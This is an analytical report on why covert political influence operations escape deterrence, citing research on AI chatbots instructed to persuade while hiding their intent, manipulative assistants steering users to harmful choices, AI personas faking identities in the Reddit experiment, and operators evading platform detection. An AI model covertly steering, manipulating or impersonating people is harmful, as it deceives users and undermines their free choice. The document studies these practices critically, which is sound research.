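Unlike a hacker, a persuader doesn't need to break into a system, because people read posts and talk to chatbots of their own accord. A company that biases its own chatbot already has all the access it needs. Discovery also undoes less of a persuader's work. An engineer can shut a hacker out by patching the server, but a voter may keep an idea after its source is exposed because she has forgotten where she got it or has since found her own reasons for it.

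Other parts of the theory apply better here. Each additional reader might notice the influence. Influence also works through people, who garble the message, lose interest or draw the opposite conclusion. Maschmeyer recounts how Russia tried in 2013 to turn Ukrainians against an agreement with the European Union, partly through a series of rock concerts that had no measurable effect. Diplomatic pressure did get President Viktor Yanukovych to withdraw from the negotiations, but tens of thousands of people then protested, and within months his government had collapsed.

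In his 2021 article, Maschmeyer called for research on influence operations. For *Donetsk don’t tell* (2025), Maschmeyer, Abrahams and colleagues surveyed 903 Ukrainians before the full-scale invasion of 2022. They asked people which of 36 kinds of media they used, and whether they had heard and agreed with 15 Russian disinformation narratives, such as the claim that the West wants to buy up all Ukrainian land. They then compared three television channels owned by a well-known ally of Vladimir Putin with anonymous channels on the messaging app Telegram.

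The Telegram channels hid their sponsors better. Ukrainian intelligence had attributed only two of the five to Russia. But the Telegram channels together had about 428,000 subscribers, less than one per cent of the population, and only about 18 per cent of the messages in the sample carried any of the narratives. More than 20 per cent of the respondents regularly watched one of the television channels. Watching the television channels correlated with agreement with 14 of the 15 narratives, while following the Telegram channels correlated with agreement with none.

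So the channels with better-hidden sponsors had less reach and less apparent effect, as the theory predicts, but the survey cannot show that television changed anyone's mind. More people agreed with the narratives than had heard them (53 against 38 per cent for the most familiar one), so viewers may have picked channels that matched their existing views. Even regular viewers were only 13 per cent more likely to want closer relations with Russia. Telegram readers also knew they were reading political commentary, even if they didn't know who was behind it, so they are weak evidence about influence that nobody notices at all. A stealth chatbot experiment and the record of open and covert election interventions are more direct tests of whether hiding influence weakens it.

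Governments can use open and covert influence together. In the McCourt School's *Full-Spectrum Propaganda, Explained*, Renée DiResta and Josh Goldstein of Georgetown University describe how well-resourced states combine broadcasters, diplomats' accounts and state-run news sites with networks of covert personas. A state can use the open channels for reach and the covert ones for messages it doesn't want traced back to it.

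### The argument from weak effects

A simpler argument for the same view is that most political persuasion changes few minds, whether or not anyone hides it. People discount sources they don't know, skip political content when they can, and already hold views on the subjects that campaigns care about. If that is right, most manipulation that escapes detection has little effect.

The Russian campaign on Twitter before the 2016 American election is a good test of the view that hidden influence limits itself. Staff of the Internet Research Agency, an organisation closely linked to the Russian government, posed as Americans. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users repeatedly during the election campaign and matched their answers to the posts in their feeds.

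Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the Russian campaign's posts and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. They estimate that at least 32 million American users could have seen the posts in the eight months before the election, but one per cent of their respondents accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure, and ten per cent for 98 per cent. People who called themselves strong Republicans, and so were likely to support Donald Trump already, got about nine times as many of the posts as Democrats or independents did. In the last month before the election, the average respondent's feed contained about four posts a day from the Russian accounts, 35 from American politicians and 106 from national news media.

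This is good evidence against a large effect on ordinary users, but it doesn't rule out other effects. One per cent of 1,496 is 15 people, far too few to show what heavy exposure does. The researchers counted posts that appeared in a feed, whether or not anyone read them, and did not assign exposure at random. They looked only at Twitter, while Facebook put its own potential audience for Russian content at 126 million. A survey of this size could have missed a shift of a fraction of a percentage point, or an effect on a few journalists who then changed their coverage. The posts also came from strangers and predated generative AI.

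Some operations may not be trying to persuade anyone. According to Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, Russia's operations now mostly aim to change what people talk about. Researchers at Clemson University tracked invented stories about the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, through social media and into Google searches. DiResta argued in an April 2026 essay, summarised in Boston Global Forum's *When Virality Is The Message* (2026), that AI propaganda often aims simply to spread, and that people share funny or shocking things without necessarily believing them. Opinion surveys could completely miss the effect of such a campaign. But a campaign that succeeds by getting people to talk can hide only its sponsor, and it leaves investigators plenty of material.

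The claim that people discount unfamiliar sources also looks weaker than it did in 2016. In October 2026 a video, probably made with AI and linked to Russia, falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes how Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated the falsehoods. Someone who would ignore an anonymous account may well believe an assistant she uses every day. Her habit of scrolling past political posts also won't protect her if she asks the assistant about the candidate.

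### What AI could loosen

DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, distinguishes AI's role in producing influence campaigns from its role in making them effective. Generative AI can make the campaigns larger and better, but it remains uncertain whether they influence public opinion. Iranian state propagandists have used Anthropic's model Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns, and a former editor-in-chief of the Russian outlet Sputnik Moldova has used it to mass-produce articles. Both used Claude for production, and producing more articles does not persuade more people if nobody reads them.

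AI loosens the limits that cost and speed place on hidden influence. A spy might need years to learn a language that a model already writes fluently, and a model can adapt one message to many audiences in minutes. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the American National Security Agency, said in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) that the efficiency, speed and scale were unlike anything seen before. This weakens the claim that a carefully tailored operation must be slow, at least when it targets an audience rather than a power station.

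It is less clear whether AI lets an operation grow without being discovered. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026) explains that repetition used to expose networks of fake accounts, and that AI has removed much of this advantage for defenders. If every post can be worded differently, a large network is harder to recognize. Yet operators don't seem to trust AI to hide them. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, a contractor's analysis of accounts on X, finds that Russia and China have not flooded the platform with low-quality content. They run accounts that behave more like people, partly to avoid the platforms' automated detection. If the contractor is right, operators still have to weigh scale against the risk of discovery, because they could post far more than they do. The owner of a commercial model may also notice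 when an operation uses it. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (2026) covers two operations that used fake journalists and a think tank.

The effect on control is even less clear. Maschmeyer expected AI to help attackers manage large cyber operations and defenders detect them. Healey was less optimistic, because new technologies have often favoured attackers and few defenders can afford the best tools. In an influence operation, AI can replace some of the employees who might leak the plan or stray from the message, although a model may refuse a task or write something its operator didn't want. A chatbot that adjusts its pitch gives the operator more control over the conversation than a Telegram post would, but no more control over what the person does a month later or what she tells her friends.

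The trilemma applies better to a foreign state than to a company that steers its own chatbot, because the company can change the answers for all its users overnight. But even the company can't be sure that the new answers will change how people vote.

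## The view that the missing part is the will to respond

A third view is that deterrence fails because the injured government does nothing, or waits until a response no longer matters. Its proponents agree that influence operations often go unpunished, but they don't think concealment is the reason, because investigators find many of the operations and can usually say which state was responsible.

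On this view, the weak factor in the condition for deterrence is the chance of a response. In the invented numbers for an open threat, the chances of detection and attribution are 0.9 each, the penalty is 100 and the gain is 10. The gain exceeds the expected penalty unless the defender responds to at least about one case in eight. A state that expects a response to only one case in twenty faces an expected penalty of about 4, so it will go ahead even though it expects to be caught. Perfect detection and attribution would raise the expected penalty only to 5.

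Some operations do come to light. *A Government Practitioner's Guide to Countering Online Foreign Covert Influence* (Band, 2021) describes how several American agencies exposed Russian and Iranian operations before the 2020 election, which Band worked on at the Defense Department. But nobody can count undetected operations, so the view is better supported on why known operations go unanswered than on what share of all operations is known.

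### Why governments keep quiet

A government that names a foreign operation joins an argument among its own citizens. Hedling and Ördén (2025), in *Disinformation, Deterrence and the Politics of Attribution*, think most writing on the subject misses this because it borrows from cyber security, where attribution is mainly the technical problem of tracing an attack to its source. Voters don't support the hacking of a power station, but a foreign campaign usually repeats things that some of them sincerely believe. If the government denounces the campaign, those voters may think it is calling them dupes or traitors, and their opponents may welcome the accusation.

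Hedling and Ördén call this predicament an "uncertainty loop". At home, officials can't measure how much harm the operation is doing or predict how naming it will affect public trust and relations between the parties. Abroad, they don't know whether an accusation will look strong or reveal a weakness, or whether it will hurt or please the perpetrator. It is a loop because each decision changes the situation and creates new uncertainties for the next one. An accusation that seems too risky in October may be safe in December, but by then people are asking why the government said nothing in October.

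This is roughly what happened in the United States in 2016. The FBI opened an investigation into Russian interference in July. President Obama announced sanctions on 29 December, about seven weeks after the vote, and the intelligence agencies published their main report in January. Donald Trump had been telling his supporters that the election was rigged, and many of them would have seen a Democratic president making an accusation that helped Hillary Clinton as proof. A Senate committee later concluded that the administration had held back partly because it feared appearing to act for one candidate and undermining confidence in the election. The administration had also worried about provoking Russia.

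On 7 October American officials publicly blamed the Russian government for hacking and leaking emails from political organisations, so Hedling and Ördén are not quite right that the administration refrained from attribution during the campaign. But the officials announced no penalty and didn't mention the fake American accounts on social media. The Senate committee also found that officials had incomplete information and few options, so a lack of will was only part of the problem.

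The German election of 2021 is a purer case of silence, although the evidence about motives is thinner. Annalena Baerbock, the Green candidate for chancellor, opposed the Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline from Russia. Doctored nude pictures of her circulated along with a false story that she had been a sex worker, and researchers linked the campaign to Russian state media and other Russian actors. The government blamed no foreign state. Hedling and Ördén suggest that it wanted to avoid dividing voters further, since German media were themselves asking whether a mother could do the job, and the foreign smears were hard to separate from "home-grown misogyny". They treat the silence as a deliberate choice, which they call non-attribution. But from outside, a government that chooses silence looks much like one that isn't sure whom to blame, and they say only that the silence was "likely" deliberate.

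They also suggest that silence can deter by preserving ambiguity about the threat. This is hard to believe because, as Schelling pointed out, a threat has to reach the person it is meant to stop. An operator who hears nothing may conclude that nobody noticed or cared.

Governments can also let somebody else make the accusation, which Hedling and Ördén call diffused attribution. During the pandemic many Europeans distrusted lockdowns and vaccines, and opposition parties could have used any accusation by their own government as evidence of overreach. The European Union's diplomatic service instead published reports that named Russia and China as sources of coordinated disinformation. This spared national governments some of the political damage, but EU DisinfoLab, an independent research group, objected that the overwhelming majority of the false information came from inside the EU, and urged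 the institutions to be cautious about blaming Russia.

Band also recommends that a company announce politically charged operations, because the public may find its announcement more credible than one from a government that could be acting for partisan reasons. But a government can't order a private company to speak up, and a company may have its own reasons to stay silent, especially if the influence came from its own product. For minor operations, Band prefers quiet exposure through diplomatic channels or warnings to the companies involved.

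If Hedling and Ördén are right, an operator can make a response less likely without hiding the operation any better. The operator would do best to interfere on behalf of one side shortly before a close election, when any accusation will look most partisan.

### What international law counts as coercion

A government that does want to respond may also doubt that any rule has been broken. International law forbids states to intervene in each other's affairs. The standard statement of this rule comes from the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*, a case about American support for the contra rebels. The court held that a prohibited intervention must concern matters that a state is entitled to decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy. It must also interfere with those choices through coercion, which the court called the "very essence"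 of the offence.

The court didn't define coercion. According to the Cyber Policy Portal, an online database of national policies, Denmark's official position is that neither treaties nor customary law define it. Lawyers still broadly agree that a threat of invasion is coercive and ordinary diplomacy isn't. According to *Prohibition of intervention*, a guide from the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre CCDCOE, merely influencing a state by persuasion or propaganda does not amount to coercion.

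Most influence operations therefore seem to fall outside the rule. A voter who reads a Russian post signed by a fictitious Texan still votes as she pleases. If the operation breaches no rule, the injured state may not take countermeasures. These are acts, such as suspending a treaty obligation, that would normally be illegal but that a state may use against another that has wronged it. This would benefit anyone who prefers influence to threats, because the targets' sense of having chosen freely, which keeps them from complaining, would also keep the operation legal.

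Several lawyers have tried to close this gap. Marko Milanovic distinguishes two kinds of coercion, which he calls extortion and control. In extortion, one state makes a demand and threatens harm if the other refuses. This is what the rest of this report calls coercion, and the victim always knows about it. In control, a state deprives the victim of a choice without demanding anything. The clearest example is hacking the machines that count votes. The victim need not know, and Milanovic argues that requiring knowledge would be absurd, since such an operation works best if nobody discovers it. If officials knew that the count was false, they could annul the election and rerun it.

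This reading fits what some governments now say. Australia counts cyber operations that manipulate an electoral system to alter a result as intervention. The British attorney general has said that disruptive cyber operations might be coercive even if nobody can identify a specific act that the victim was forced to take. The reading also explains why the court treated American funding of the contras as intervention, although giving money to rebels isn't a demand on the government they are fighting.

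The control model works less well for persuasion, because a foreign state that changes voters' minds hasn't taken control of the vote count. Milanovic accepts that a disinformation campaign could in principle be severe enough to qualify, but expects states to agree more easily about hacked voting machines, whose effects they can measure. Nobody has a good way to measure how much a campaign changed an election, and a government trying to prove severity would have to address results like those of Eady and colleagues, who found no meaningful effect of Russian posts on Twitter in 2016.

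Wheatley (2020), in *Foreign Interference in Elections under the Non-intervention Principle*, goes further and treats a disinformation campaign as coercive if its purpose is to paralyse policy or to manipulate the views of the population. Wheatley complains that disagreement about the law leaves a grey zone in which foreign powers can apparently act with impunity, and this reading would shrink that zone considerably. But the scope of the rule would then depend almost entirely on the meaning of "manipulate", which philosophers can't agree on. A broad definition would cover a good deal of ordinary propaganda, including the foreign broadcasting that many democracies fund, and those democracies are unlikely to accept a rule that condemns it.

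Jens David Ohlin, another legal scholar, prefers to rely on a people's right to self-determination instead of coercion. An election is how a people decides its own future, and foreigners who pose as citizens corrupt that decision even if they force nobody. This approach suits covert operations better than either reading of coercion, because the false identity becomes part of the wrong. It is less useful against a foreign broadcaster that campaigns under its own name. The main objection is that states have mostly invoked self-determination in disputes about colonies and secession, and few have treated it as a rule about election campaigns.

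Others think the court was wrong to require coercion at all, and point to the inter-American treaties in which states first wrote the rule down. They may be right about the history, but Milanovic observes that every state that has recently published a position on intervention in cyberspace mentions coercion as a requirement, and none has asked to drop it.

None of these proposals does much about a company that slants its own chatbot, so domestic law would have to deal with that. The non-intervention rule binds only states, so it would apply only if the company were acting on a state's behalf. Some governments, including those of Germany and New Zealand, also require intent, and a slant may emerge from training without anyone intending it.

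The legal obstacle is real but easy to exaggerate. A state can expel diplomats, cut aid or prosecute an operation's agents under its own laws even if the operation broke no international law. Proving a breach would also leave questions open, since the International Court of Justice declined in 1986 to say which direct reactions are open to a victim of intervention. A clear rule would give states a reason for responding that allies could endorse and that domestic opponents would find harder to call partisan. That would make a response easier, and so perhaps more likely.

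### What voters want their government to do

Elected governments also look to the public before they retaliate. Tomz and Weeks (2020), in *Public Opinion and Foreign Electoral Intervention*, tested how Americans would react if they learned that a foreign country had interfered in a presidential election. Their respondents read about an imaginary 2024 contest, and the researchers varied at random whether the country was China, Pakistan or Turkey and whether it favoured the Democrat or the Republican. (They left out Russia, presumably because so many Americans had already made up their minds about it.)

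In one version, the country publicly endorsed a candidate. In another, it added a threat to rethink its economic and military relations with the United States if the other candidate won. In a third, its agents gave the favoured campaign $50 million, spread embarrassing lies about the opponent, spread embarrassing truths, or hacked into voting machines to add votes. Some respondents given this third version read that the country was certainly responsible, and others that there was a 95, 75 or 50 per cent chance that it was. In the last version, the country stayed out, and a rumour that it had planned to interfere was false.

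The favoured candidate won in every version, including the one with no interference. This was sensible because people whose candidate has just lost may be angry anyway, and the comparison lets the researchers separate that anger from respondents' reaction to the foreign country. Respondents then said whether they would trust the result and whether they would support each of four responses: cutting off diplomatic relations, imposing economic sanctions, threatening military force and launching a strike.

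Tomz and Weeks found that even modest forms of interference divided people by party. Americans were more likely to condemn the foreign country, lose faith in democracy and want retaliation when it had sided with the other party than when it had helped their own. They rejected a military response even when their own party was the victim. Tomz and Weeks conclude that a foreign power can use electoral interference to divide and weaken a rival without provoking the demand for retaliation that usually follows a military attack.

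This is good evidence that the will to respond is missing, because the study's design rules out most other explanations. Tomz and Weeks told their respondents exactly what had happened and checked that they had read it, so nobody failed to notice. Even so, support for retaliation depended on who had benefited. If the party that benefits wins the election, the people with the least reason to retaliate will decide whether to do so.

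When ABC News asked President Trump in 2019 about accepting information on an opponent from a foreign government, he said, "It's not interference." Within days, Tomz and Weeks (2019) published *What Americans really think about foreign interference in U.S. elections*, in which they drew on their experiment and warned that partisan bias could complicate a bipartisan response. Partisanship doesn't rule out a response altogether, though, since Trump's own Treasury Department had imposed sanctions in March 2018 over the 2016 interference.

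The results come from answers about a hypothetical event, and people may care more or less when a real election is at stake. They also come from one unusually polarised country. In a later article, Tomz and Weeks ask whether polarisation makes Americans uniquely tolerant or whether citizens of other democracies would react the same way.

### Rivals who keep each other's secrets

Governments don't always want public anger. In his 2018 book *Secret Wars*, the political scientist Austin Carson argues that a state that detects a rival's covert action will sometimes help keep it secret. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots flew against American aircraft in planes with Chinese or North Korean markings. American intelligence knew, partly from hearing Russian over the radio, but Washington didn't announce it. If the American public had learned that Soviet airmen were killing Americans, it might have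 demanded a wider war, which neither government wanted. Each side could also take the other's discretion as a sign that it meant to keep the war limited.

In Carson's account, the secrecy that matters is secrecy from third parties and the public, and the rival may know everything. A government's knowledge of an operation is therefore separate from the public's. An influence operation could likewise be well known to intelligence services but completely unknown to the voters it targets. The fear of provoking Russia that the Senate committee described in 2016 resembles Carson's logic, although the fear of appearing partisan does not.

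The parallel has limits. American airmen could shoot at the Soviet pilots whether or not newspapers wrote about them, but voters can't discount an influence operation they don't know about, so a government that keeps it secret leaves them exposed. Shared secrecy is also harder to maintain when social media companies, AI developers and independent researchers can publish what they find. And governments sometimes act without saying so publicly. The Obama administration, for example, warned Russia privately in 2016 before it announced any penalty. A private warning can deter if the recipient believes it, but outsiders may never learn of it, so the public record probably makes governments look more passive than they are.

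### Whether anyone feels wronged

Those who think that unnoticed influence escapes deterrence can reasonably reply that voters who were persuaded without noticing don't complain, so governments may lack the will to respond because nobody is pressing them to. If so, a response is unlikely partly because the influence is hidden, and it is a mistake to treat the two as separate causes. The respondents in the American experiment had been told what happened, and many of them would presumably have demanded nothing otherwise.

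Those who think that hidden influence limits itself can instead reply that a weak response is often right, because a government loses very little by ignoring posts that nobody read. Band, who favours exposing operations, concedes that many barely reach their audience and that exaggerating them may encourage the people responsible.

The German case fits the first of these replies poorly. Baerbock knew about the smears against her and had good reason to feel wronged, but the government accused nobody during the election campaign. However, the smears were meant to influence voters, who had no such grievance. In May 2024 Baerbock, by then foreign minister, publicly accused Russian military hackers of interfering in German politics. But Russia had invaded Ukraine in the meantime, and Germany no longer had a friendly relationship to protect.

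## Do people notice AI influence, and does noticing protect them?

People who notice an attempt to influence them may object to it, resist it, both, or neither. Those who think unnoticed influence escapes deterrence assume that people rarely notice it, while advocates of public education as a solution assume that people who notice will resist. Recent experiments support the first assumption more than the second.

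### What psychologists would expect

Psychologists and marketing researchers studied how people notice persuasion long before chatbots existed. In 1994 Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed the persuasion knowledge model, which holds that people learn over their lives how others try to persuade them, and reinterpret a message once they recognise the tactic behind it. For example, a shopper takes a sales assistant's praise of how a jacket suits her as a compliment until she remembers that the assistant earns commission. She then discounts the compliment and may think less of the shop.

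Reactance is the urge to win back a freedom that someone seems to be taking away. A voter who hears that she must support a candidate may turn against him partly to show that she can. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, explain that the urge is stronger when the freedom is more important, so it should be strong on political questions that people care about.

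In research on forewarning, people who learn in advance that someone will try to persuade them tend to change their minds less. The warning gives them a reason to think of counterarguments.

If the target doesn't notice an attempt to influence her, the persuasion knowledge model predicts that she will take the message at face value, and reactance theory predicts that she won't push back, because nothing seems to threaten her freedom. She can still reject a weak argument or hold on to a strong opinion, but she doesn't allow for the motives of whoever is behind the message. Forewarning could still help her, because the warning comes from somebody else. A voter who has heard that chatbots can be slanted may be on her guard even if she sees nothing wrong with the answer she gets.

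### Shopping with a biased assistant

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether people notice when an AI system steers them. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Software secretly selected a random fifth of the books shown to each person and marked them as sponsored, so someone choosing without any influence would pick a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time.

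Some participants used an ordinary search engine. The others talked to a chatbot running on one of three American models (Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2) or two Chinese ones (Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2). The chatbot's instructions greatly affected the results, while the choice of model made little difference.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after learning the truth |
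|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books ranked first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| The same, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

Switching from search to chat by itself made little difference to the share of people who picked a sponsored book. Telling the chatbot to persuade them nearly tripled that share compared with search.

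After choosing, participants said whether they had perceived any bias or promotional steering, and those who had then named the books they thought the system had favoured. Each person's detection score was the share of those books that were sponsored, or zero if they had perceived no bias. When the chatbot persuaded without hiding its intent, 22.3 per cent of people reported bias and 80.1 per cent of their guesses were right, which gives the score of 17.9. When it hid its intent, the figures were 14.6 per cent and 68.0 per cent.

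About 11 per cent of people reported bias in the two versions where nobody had told the system to persuade, and their guesses about which books were favoured were not much better than chance. The software did put sponsored books first in these versions, so there was some bias to notice. Hidden persuasion raised the share reporting bias by only three or four percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance with about 400 people in each version. The guesses of people exposed to hidden persuasion show that some did notice it, but a company would struggle to tell their complaints from those it would have received anyway.

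The models' methods help explain why so few people noticed. The models praised nearly all the sponsored books, but praise did not predict which shoppers would pick one. The best predictors were caveats about the other books and flat, minimal descriptions of them. When the chatbot persuaded without hiding it, it described sponsored books in 67 more words, on average, than the rest. Outright falsehoods were rare. A shopper can't easily notice that a chatbot has undersold a novel unless she already knows what a fair description would include. A voter has the same difficulty when a chatbot gives half a line to one candidate's scandals. The links between the models' tactics and shoppers' choices are correlations, since the models chose their own tactics, and some conversations may have led to both more caveats and more sponsored picks.

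The labels and the warning directly tested whether knowing helps, and they helped little, if at all. The difference between 61.2 and 55.5 per cent could easily be due to chance, although the margins of error are also consistent with a true reduction of up to about 12 points. The labelled version also ran two weeks after the unlabelled one, with new participants, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable.

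The detection score reached only 35.1 per cent, which is odd because every sponsored book was labelled as sponsored. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people saw the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's advice. Some participants may also have thought that openly declared promotion didn't count as bias. If so, the score understates how many people noticed, and it is more striking that over half still chose a sponsored book.

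Participants could keep their book or swap it for a dollar. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept it, with no reliable difference between the versions. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. In the three persuasion versions, the share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. The rest still kept it, though they now knew someone had tried to steer their choice. This fits the prediction that people who have come to want an outcome have no grievance about it. However, most participants had already taken the dollar, so they had no book to give back.

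The stakes were low, and the task took about 11 minutes. People might check a chatbot's advice more carefully before taking out a mortgage, and they might grow more trusting or more suspicious over months of using the same assistant.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested weightier decisions, though only hypothetical ones. They gave 233 people financial or emotional dilemmas and an AI assistant, which in some cases had a hidden aim that was bad for the user. In the emotional dilemmas, people who talked to a manipulative assistant switched to a harmful option in about 42 per cent of cases, against 13 per cent for a neutral assistant. More than three quarters of those who used a manipulative assistant found it helpful.

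The researchers did not ask these participants about ulterior motives, so at least as many suspected them as mentioned them. In the financial dilemmas, 13.2 per cent mentioned them when the assistant only had a hidden aim, and 28.9 per cent when the researchers had also given it a list of established manipulation tactics. The tactics made the assistant no better at changing decisions, so a manipulator with a capable model may gain little from the flattery and false urgency that people have learned to recognise.

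### The Reddit experiment

Participants in a laboratory study may be unusually alert or careless. Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to avoid this problem by experimenting on people who didn't know they were in a study. They chose r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who changes her mind awards a "delta" to the comment that persuaded her.

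From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers posted AI-written comments from accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary people. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the AI posed as a rape victim, a worker at a domestic violence shelter and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. For some posts, a second model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from what they had written before.

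Counts of the comments differ. The forum's moderators reported about 1,700 and The Decoder 1,783, while *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a later analysis of the comments that became public, covers 1,532. According to the researchers' own draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), they replied to 1,061 posts and dropped those that were later deleted, which left 478. Comments tailored to the poster won a delta 18 per cent of the time, untailored ones 17 per cent, and ones in the forum's typical style 9 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for human comments.

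The researchers never formally published these results. The comparison also favors the AI, because the software wrote 16 replies to each post and used a tournament to pick the best, while the human figure covers every direct reply, including hasty ones. Deltas are also awarded publicly, and nobody checked whether the posters still held their new opinions a week later.

According to the draft, no user ever raised a concern that AI might have written the comments. The claim relies on the researchers' word, but it is plausible. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), readers correctly recognised only 43.0 per cent of the AI-altered posts, but 67.3 per cent of the human ones.

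But failing to spot an AI is different from failing to spot an attempt at persuasion. Everyone on r/changemyview knows that the replies are meant to change minds, because the posters have asked for that. The researchers concealed who was writing, whether the life stories were true, and how much the software had inferred about each poster. This made the experiment a covert operation rather than unnoticed influence in the strict sense. A poster who gave a delta to a supposed abuse survivor had weighed a reason, but she didn't know that the testimony behind it was invented.

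Reddit's own controls did better than its users. *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025), in the *Washington Post*, reported that the researchers had tried to launch 34 accounts. Within two weeks, shadow bans had hidden the posts of 21 of them from other users, while the other 13 stayed active. Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, said the company learned of the experiment only after it was over, so it had apparently banned suspicious accounts without discovering what connected them. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* raises the question of whether Reddit would have taken any official action if the volunteer moderators had not investigated.

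The experiment came to light because the researchers disclosed it to the moderators in March 2025, a step their university had approved as part of the study. The moderators complained to the university and told the forum's users on 26 April in a post, CMV Mod Team's *META* (2025), which listed the 13 accounts.

The university had already given the lead researcher a formal warning, but its ethics commission thought the risks minimal and told the moderators that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the information scientist Casey Fiesler called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen. Lee then announced that Reddit was preparing "formal legal demands", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers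 Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. By 30 April the researchers had decided not to publish, and the university had promised stricter reviews.

In this case, people objected strongly as soon as they knew. One moderator, Logan MacGregor, told the *Washington Post* that he felt violated, although he thought the researchers had meant well. People were angry about the deception and the use of people without their consent, whether or not anyone regretted a change of opinion. This weakens the idea that successful influence leaves nobody with a grievance. But they objected only after the researchers told the moderators what they had done, which a hostile operator would not do. The consequences, a warning and an abandoned paper, would also do little to deter an intelligence service.

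### Whether a warning helps people resist

The best evidence that awareness can protect people comes from *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026). In two experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed a political topic with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Some first read a short warning that chatbots can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue.

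The warning cut the change in people's views by about 48 per cent, with a margin of error of roughly 11 points, and trust in AI hardly fell. In the second experiment, also telling some participants which side the chatbot would argue for made no detectable difference. This is encouraging because a general warning may be enough, and nobody has to detect a particular slant before issuing one.

The effect is smaller than it sounds because there wasn't much persuasion to begin with. With both experiments pooled, the warning reduced the shift by about two points on a 100-point scale. People may also have reported less change because the warning implied that they ought to resist, although the measure in the first experiment included a decision about where to donate $100. Everyone read the warning just before the conversation and answered questions just after it, whereas in ordinary life people might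 see such a notice once, when they sign up, and never think of it again.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, warned people about partisan bias instead. Their 2,144 American respondents each held a view that most economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves, and ChatGPT tried to talk them out of it. Some first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The strongest warning added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

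This strongest message reduced persuasion by 28 per cent, so most of the effect remained. Of the people who saw no message, 34.4 per cent completely reversed their view, compared with 22.1 per cent of those who saw this one. Those who read it also wrote more and argued more with ChatGPT, as research on forewarning would predict, and didn't simply dismiss what it told them.

ChatGPT had the same instructions in every conversation, including an instruction to stay truthful, so the warned respondents were resisting what most economists would consider a fair correction. Suspicion can make people resist good arguments as well as bad ones, and a manipulator could exploit this by spreading doubts about an honest chatbot.

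The two political experiments seem hard to reconcile with the shopping experiment, where labels and a warning made little difference. One possible explanation is that people need counterarguments to resist influence. A voter who already has an opinion about housing or taxes can find some once she is on her guard, but a reader choosing between five unfamiliar novels has none, and knowing that one is sponsored doesn't tell her which of the others is better. The warnings also differed. Orchinik and Rand warned people that a chatbot might mislead them by presenting one side selectively, whereas the shoppers learned only that it would promote some of the books. No experiment has yet compared the two kinds of warning on the same task.

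These results also affect how often people must notice hidden influence for deterrence by denial to work. The earlier threshold, a 0.4 chance of noticing, assumed that influence fails completely on anyone who notices it. If noticing only halves the effect, the threshold rises to 0.5, and if it removes 28 per cent of the effect, to about 0.56. Among the shoppers whom the chatbot tried to persuade without a label, the share who reported bias was between 0.15 and 0.22.

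### Labels and training

Labels that only identify AI as the writer do less. *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a German experiment in which such a label had little effect on how people rated a short text about nutrition. Only about 42 per cent of those shown the label remembered any mention of a source, so many had probably overlooked it. But that can't be the whole explanation. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* covers a study in which GPT-4o argued with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another belief that most experts would reject. Its arguments worked whether or not people recognised that they came from an AI. The title of a paper by Gallegos and colleagues, cited in *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025), states a similar result: *Labeling messages as AI-generated does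 not reduce their persuasive effects*.

One explanation comes from the persuasion knowledge model, in which people reinterpret a message when they recognise a persuasion tactic. The label "written by AI" identifies the author but does not reveal a tactic. A user of the slanted chatbot already knows she is talking to an AI, so she would learn nothing new from a label.

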